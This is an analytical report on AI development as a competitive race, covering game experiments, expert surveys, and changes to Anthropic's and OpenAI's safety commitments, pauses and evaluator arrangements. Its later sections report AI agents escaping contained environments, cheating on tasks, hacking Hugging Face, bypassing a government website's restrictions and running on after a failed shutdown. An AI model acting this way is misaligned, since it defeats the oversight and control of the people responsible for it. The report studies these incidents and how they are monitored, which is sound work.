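The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Simpler versions put the multiplier at about 2.3. The preregistered analysis gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so the higher figures may partly reflect such pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

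Players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. They may simply have been reciprocating, as people often do in repeated games that have nothing to do with racing. Fernández Domingos and Han note that "tit for tat", or copying the other player's last move, is among the most common strategies in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. But this result is only just significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. If the analysis ignores players' previous choices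 when estimating the effect of position, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices overall.

### What the game leaves out

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Players earned 1.4 points more per round by choosing Unsafe rather than Safe, whatever their rival did, and some might have chosen it even without a race to win. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that faced the same choice without a rival.

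A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if they could hurt someone else, or less careful if someone else shared the loss. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so when the risk was highest, a player could do better by staying just behind a reckless rival. In a real AI race, a company that came second would not be protected from a catastrophe that the winner caused.

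The players were also people paid a few pounds for a study of about 20 minutes, not companies with customers, regulators and safety staff to consider, and the game's instructions didn't mention AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the experiment but cautions that how far it applies to real development depends on its assumptions. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a competitor's caution depends on what its rival does, but little evidence of how large that effect would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

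Older experiments on contests come closer to testing competition itself. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risks when this improved their position relative to others, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took more of the prize. This fits the prediction that a large prize for coming first makes competitors less careful. But the effect varied with the rules of the contest, the players' gender and whether they had won or lost before. Few of these experiments involved a repeated race in which risky choices brought both faster progress and growing danger. Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment is a partial exception.

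### Whether calling it a race changes anything

Critics of describing AI development as a race say that it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same choice and describing it as a race to only one of them. Fernández Domingos and Han gave all their players the same description, so their experiment doesn't test this. A brief search found no study that tests whether the word "race" changes people's choices or their support for regulation.

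The case against describing AI development as a race therefore rests on argument and on what politicians say. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation. It cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 where Senator Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

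These remarks show that people use the race as an argument against strict rules, but they might have opposed such rules anyway. Talk of a race can also accompany calls for caution. In his January 2025 farewell address, which the same paper cites, President Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but also warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place".

Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of an AI race takes hold. That is plausible, but an experiment with members of the public couldn't settle it, because a small number of Chinese officials would make that decision.

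### How experts rate the danger

Experts can consider factors that a short game leaves out, such as secrecy, lobbying and tension between countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

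Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so an accident that killed nobody could count. The estimates aren't comparable with Gan's, which concern a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

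Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, between "substantial" and "severe", and tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance of a catastrophe from competition if companies and governments carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%), and a 7% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

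The drop suggests that these experts consider competition unusually manageable. Concentration of power started at a similar level, 18%, but fell only to 11%. One expert wrote that, with a little coordination, industry could do some "very easy things" to cool the race, but was less certain about competition between countries. However, the study didn't specify which efforts to consider, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and the result doesn't show which ones would work.

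The survey also can't show whether competition makes AI less safe, because the definition given to the experts described an AI "race" that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts were judging how bad the results of such a race might be. An expert who thought competition makes companies more careful could only have expressed this by giving a low score.

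The experts may also be more worried than other well-informed people. Some volunteered for the survey, and according to the study, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. When all the experts chose their three most concerning risks, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few had seen firsthand how such a company decides whether to delay a release.

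The experts' written reasons are useful because they describe how competition could cause harm, and researchers can check these claims against what companies do. One expert compared AI companies with carmakers and chemical firms, and expected them to release models even when they knew serious harm was likely. Another warned that competition leads developers to lobby for weaker rules. A third read the other comments, concluded that many severe accidents could start with companies cutting corners to move faster, and gave competition a worse score.

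Experts' views may match the results of formal models partly because the experts have read the models. The study cites *Racing to the Precipice* and Askell and colleagues when it explains why developers might neglect safety, and Han was one of the experts. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had formed their views independently of the models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar limitation because it reviews existing research rather than measuring the effects of competition. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies including the EU and the UN. The report states in a heading that competition "intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs", but it is more cautious in the text below, where it states that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face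 competitive disadvantages" and that countries may face similar trade-offs.

The report notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. But it finds only "limited evidence" on whether such measures work in the long term. It reviews only research from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the changes developers made to their frameworks in 2026.

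## Whether developers have weakened safety practice under competition

Several experts in the Delphi survey expected AI companies to cut corners to keep up with one another. To show that this has happened, a critic needs to find a safeguard that a company dropped, shortened or made conditional, and then link the change to the company's rivals. The link is harder to establish because companies also loosen rules when they learn that a danger is smaller than they feared, when a safeguard costs too much, or when politicians stop asking for it. A company that loosens a rule to make more money may also blame its rivals because that sounds better.

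One way to test the link is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing if it had no rivals.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first safety framework, from September 2023, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither passage makes an exception for what other companies do.

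Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For today's dangers, Anthropic's plans for itself are almost the same as its recommendations for all developers. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone. The plans and recommendations differ much more for a model that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, or greatly speed it up. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't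 use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings, but it doesn't guarantee that these measures will be enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some situations, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
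| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

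Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Without a clear lead, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were being careful. Judging by public models, Anthropic and OpenAI were level in autumn 2026, so Anthropic could hardly claim such a lead. The policy therefore contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a delay would set Anthropic back most.

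### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests were less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing didn't prove that the danger was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that a single company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

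Without rivals, unclear test results and missing safeguards would have been reasons for Anthropic to wait until the results were clearer and the safeguards existed. They became reasons to drop the promise because other companies might go ahead in the meantime. Competition was therefore essential to Anthropic's reasoning, although a long pause would have cost it revenue even without rivals.

Anthropic mainly feared that careless developers would set the pace if others paused, but it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore loosened its promise in response to what its rivals might do. That fits the definition of a race to the bottom, even if no rival had yet forced the change.

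Anthropic loosened a promise about future models, but it said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also added some requirements, and must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must both approve the report.

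People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change inside the company, argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies, and that if it had been, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

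The commenter has the stronger argument. A company can reserve the right to change a promise without telling people that the promise depends on its competitors, and the summary of the 2025 version included no such condition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi shares GovAI's worry about other developers and asks why they should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

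### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made part of its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) conditional on what other developers do. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival did and judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it.

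This condition alone wouldn't prevent such a race. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more careful than the rival. If every other developer had a similar clause, they could all do the same, and the industry's standard would end up just above that of its worst member.

The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition. The condition also protects least when a careless rival has already made a capability widely available, because one more poorly protected model then adds little to the total danger. That argument might be sound for a single company, but if several companies each made it in turn, together they could add a lot of danger.

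Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Some of the loosening in OpenAI's framework has no obvious link to competition. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. It explained that persuasion often needs solutions across society, and that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision also tightened the framework by giving AI self-improvement its own category. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

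### Faster testing and missing evidence

OpenAI has also changed its testing to suit more frequent releases. It explained in the 2025 framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it needed tests for "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI periodically checks that these tests work by using slower methods, such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside experts. If a model's scores stay below levels that OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further testing is needed.

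A company can repeat automated tests on every new version, while Anthropic's experience suggests that a laboratory study may be out of date before it ends. But Anthropic also found that quick tests could no longer show that the biological danger from its models was low. OpenAI attributes its new approach to technical progress and doesn't mention pressure from rivals. Frequent releases are one of the main ways AI companies compete, however, so competition may well have contributed.

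Companies have also been slow to report some incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. The authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. TechSpot does not link the delay to competition, and a company without rivals might also be slow to report something so embarrassing.

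Mills reports that the latest models show less of how they reach their answers, even as the companies' leaders propose more outside checks. Competition could explain the change, because rival companies can learn from a model's reasoning, but Mills doesn't give the companies' reasons.

The clearest case of competition limiting disclosure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

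A company without rivals would have had no reason to make these redactions. They matter because the evidence concerns one of the main dangers in Anthropic's framework, which is that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive very quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

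Keeping such evidence secret may also make people safer, since methods for speeding up AI research would help careless developers too. Complete openness ends the race in Gan's model, but if Anthropic alone published everything, it would mainly help its competitors catch up.

### When one company refuses a customer

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics replied that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

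If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, the department would have had to accept the company's limits or go without a frontier model. Competition gave the department an alternative, so Anthropic's refusal restricted the military's use of AI less than it otherwise would have.

This still isn't a clear case of a company lowering its standards because of a rival. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. The government pressed the companies to accept more uses, and would presumably have wanted those uses however many AI companies there were. OpenAI lowered its standards only if it agreed to something it would have refused without a contract to win, and Axios' account doesn't show whether it did.

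Unlike a promise to pause, Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms harmed the company immediately. Anthropic accepted that harm in the same period as it gave up its promise to pause, which suggests that competition doesn't weaken all of a company's principles equally. The company could refuse the terms and still develop new models as fast as before, whereas a pause would have made it fall behind the leading developers.

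### Resignations and outside assessments

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then echoed the warning, Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

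Resignations like these are evidence that well-informed people distrust the companies' safety work. They are weaker evidence that competition is the cause, because a company can have a bad safety culture for reasons unrelated to its rivals. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of the staff. Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic and considered the current models low-risk.

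Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has given talks to people still working at AI companies. He told Mills that the companies were in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop. Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin also points to pressure from investors, since both companies were preparing to go public and AI stocks fell the week their leaders called for a slowdown. A company without rivals would also have to satisfy its investors, but it wouldn't have to worry about losing customers to a better model.

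In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affected everything they did, and that existing precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive faults. METR's October review of these arguments, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based on evidence about the models rather than opinions about Anthropic's culture.

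Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

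This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company had the right to veto it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review can't show that Anthropic's safeguards had got worse, since it covers a single moment. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve quickly too.

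### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in two months, so competition has not made it impossible to slow down. The first pause followed an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second came after OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

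OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

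OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools. Under the new system, staff were expected to stop any suspicious activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Part of this system reads the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reveal what a model is trying to do.

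The slowdown didn't delay Astra's release for long. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had released Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after first suspecting how dangerous the model was. It said that it had strengthened the safeguards for the release, but five weeks is a short time in which to design, install and test protections for a new level of risk.

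On 20 September another research model escaped from a restricted environment through a gap it found in a network filter, and asked an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff should have stopped it much sooner.

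OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned to start again. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

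OpenAI used the time to tighten its requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline training environments. OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

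Anthropic also slowed some of its training. A 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, describes how the company checked more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training.

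### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its decision to stop training and evaluation set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The setback can't have been very large, because its best public model was level with Anthropic's in both October and November. The two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether. Anthropic was slowing some of its own training during the same period, and a company can pause more easily when its main rival is also slowing down. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

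OpenAI had reasons besides safety to pause. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because demand for Astra was so high. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, since it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers.

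Any sensible company would also repair a training system that its own models had broken out of. These pauses therefore show that competition doesn't stop a developer from making urgent repairs. It is much less clear that a developer would wait six months for safety research to catch up if its rivals carried on.

### How much competition explains

Competition best explains Anthropic's conditional promise to delay and its redactions from METR's assessment, which make little sense without it. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals also responds to competition, but it only permits the company to lower its safeguards, and the decisions about Astra went against doing so. Competition is at most one of several plausible causes of the testing changes, the late report to Australia and the military contract.

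None of this shows that safeguards on the models people use have weakened. Anthropic has added protections against biological weapons since 2025, and OpenAI now monitors and contains its models more strictly than it did before July 2026. However, both companies have loosened their promises about future models.

But safeguards can improve and still not keep up with the risks. Competition gives companies a reason to develop more capable models quickly, and those models need much stronger safeguards than their predecessors. OpenAI's monitoring in July was too limited for agents that could hack another company, even though OpenAI hadn't dropped any safeguard to save time. Racing is dangerous in Gan's model for much the same reason.

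Nobody can yet measure how far behind the safeguards are. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report how their models behave on various tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Until evaluators have better methods, a developer that falls behind on safety under competitive pressure may look much like one that has kept up.

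## Whether higher standards spread between developers

Anthropic hopes that when one developer raises its standards, its rivals will do the same. AI companies have adopted many of the same safety practices, but this doesn't prove that they were competing over safety. One company may have copied another, a government may have asked them all, or they may all have reacted to the same accident. The order in which they acted and the details of what they adopted help to distinguish these explanations, because a company that only wants to look as careful as its rival will copy the visible practices and skip the expensive ones.

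### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. The idea came partly from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, which had helped Anthropic with its framework and published its own case for such policies the same month. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

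A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, and xAI posted a draft. These companies had gone more than a year without following Anthropic's example, so the deadline explains their timing better than competition does. Competition better explains why OpenAI and Google acted, since they were Anthropic's closest rivals and moved before there was a deadline, though the British request may also have influenced them. Laws in California and elsewhere later required the largest developers to produce such documents.

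The frameworks have much in common, and by December 2025 METR had published an updated comparison of their shared elements. At first, OpenAI copied even the most demanding part, Anthropic's promise to pause. It promised not to release a model whose danger remained above "medium" after safeguards, and not to keep developing one that remained above "high". Google was more tentative, calling its first version exploratory and aiming to have it working by early 2025. In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds, but each company could choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them.

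Weaker terms also spread. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals two months later. Anthropic, which had started the practice of publishing frameworks, was the last of the three to add such a condition when it qualified its promise to delay in February 2026.

A framework takes little effort to write, which helps to explain why so many companies have one. Letting outsiders examine unreleased models exposes a company's secrets and mistakes, so it is a harder test of whether good practice spreads.

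### Embedded evaluators

Developers were using outside testers years before 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Its testers included the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several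 new weaknesses.

These projects were short, and many earlier tests had been run only on nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and an outsider can't learn about those by questioning the model.

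On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, because rivals won't trust a promise they can't check. Altman replied the same day, calling the evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

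About a month later, on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms differ a good deal:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
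|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and records of earlier training and tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what belongs in those categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
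| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings | Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most details of OpenAI's arrangement come from the assessors' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

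OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

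OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth. This could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to say. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

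OpenAI's arrangement is good in some ways. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Apollo can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

Despite Anthropic's more generous access, readers still can't see much of the evidence, because it was redacted from METR's November assessment. METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out and publicly disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned that a well-informed evaluator was more worried than the company, but they couldn't check which was right.

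They also have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to refuse an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a supervisor has legal powers over the bank. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

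Even a fully independent evaluator would lack good tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. METR's work at both companies could help, since it can use similar methods at each. Cotra warns that it is premature to talk of "auditing" until companies make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove false.

### Why OpenAI followed

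Altman's reply is the most direct evidence that one developer's example can influence another. He adopted Amodei's proposal by name within a day, though no law required it. But he said pacing had already been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also describes strong outside pressure. Coxon's resignation had set off a surge of public and congressional anger that week, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position would have found it awkward to refuse a safety measure its main rival had just accepted.

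The White House accord then gave OpenAI another standard to meet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord includes oversight by the companies' boards as well as controls and audits. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* says it isn't legally binding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into regulation. The companies therefore had a reason to show that voluntary audits could work.

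Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. An outside audit can be much more limited than employee-like access. OpenAI's four pilots could plausibly satisfy the accord, but they would have fallen short of Altman's pledge.

Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI also tried to shape how outside assessors work by publishing four areas they should examine and seven principles they should follow. One principle would give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could otherwise use, but it would also let a company release other unfavorable findings when they would do it less harm.

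Customers had little to do with this. Amodei's essay put pressure on Altman mainly because the public and Congress were paying attention, and that pressure will weaken if they lose interest. Other developers didn't respond in the same way. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers Berkowitz reports as promising to admit evaluators.

### Chinese developers

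Chinese companies have long published little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. The developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

Several leading Chinese companies did more on safety in autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and dangers, for its Hy4 model. The card included independent tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu did security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

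Tencent's document follows a format that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half years earlier. Chinese models have trailed in capabilities by only about seven months, even though a model costs much more to produce than a report.

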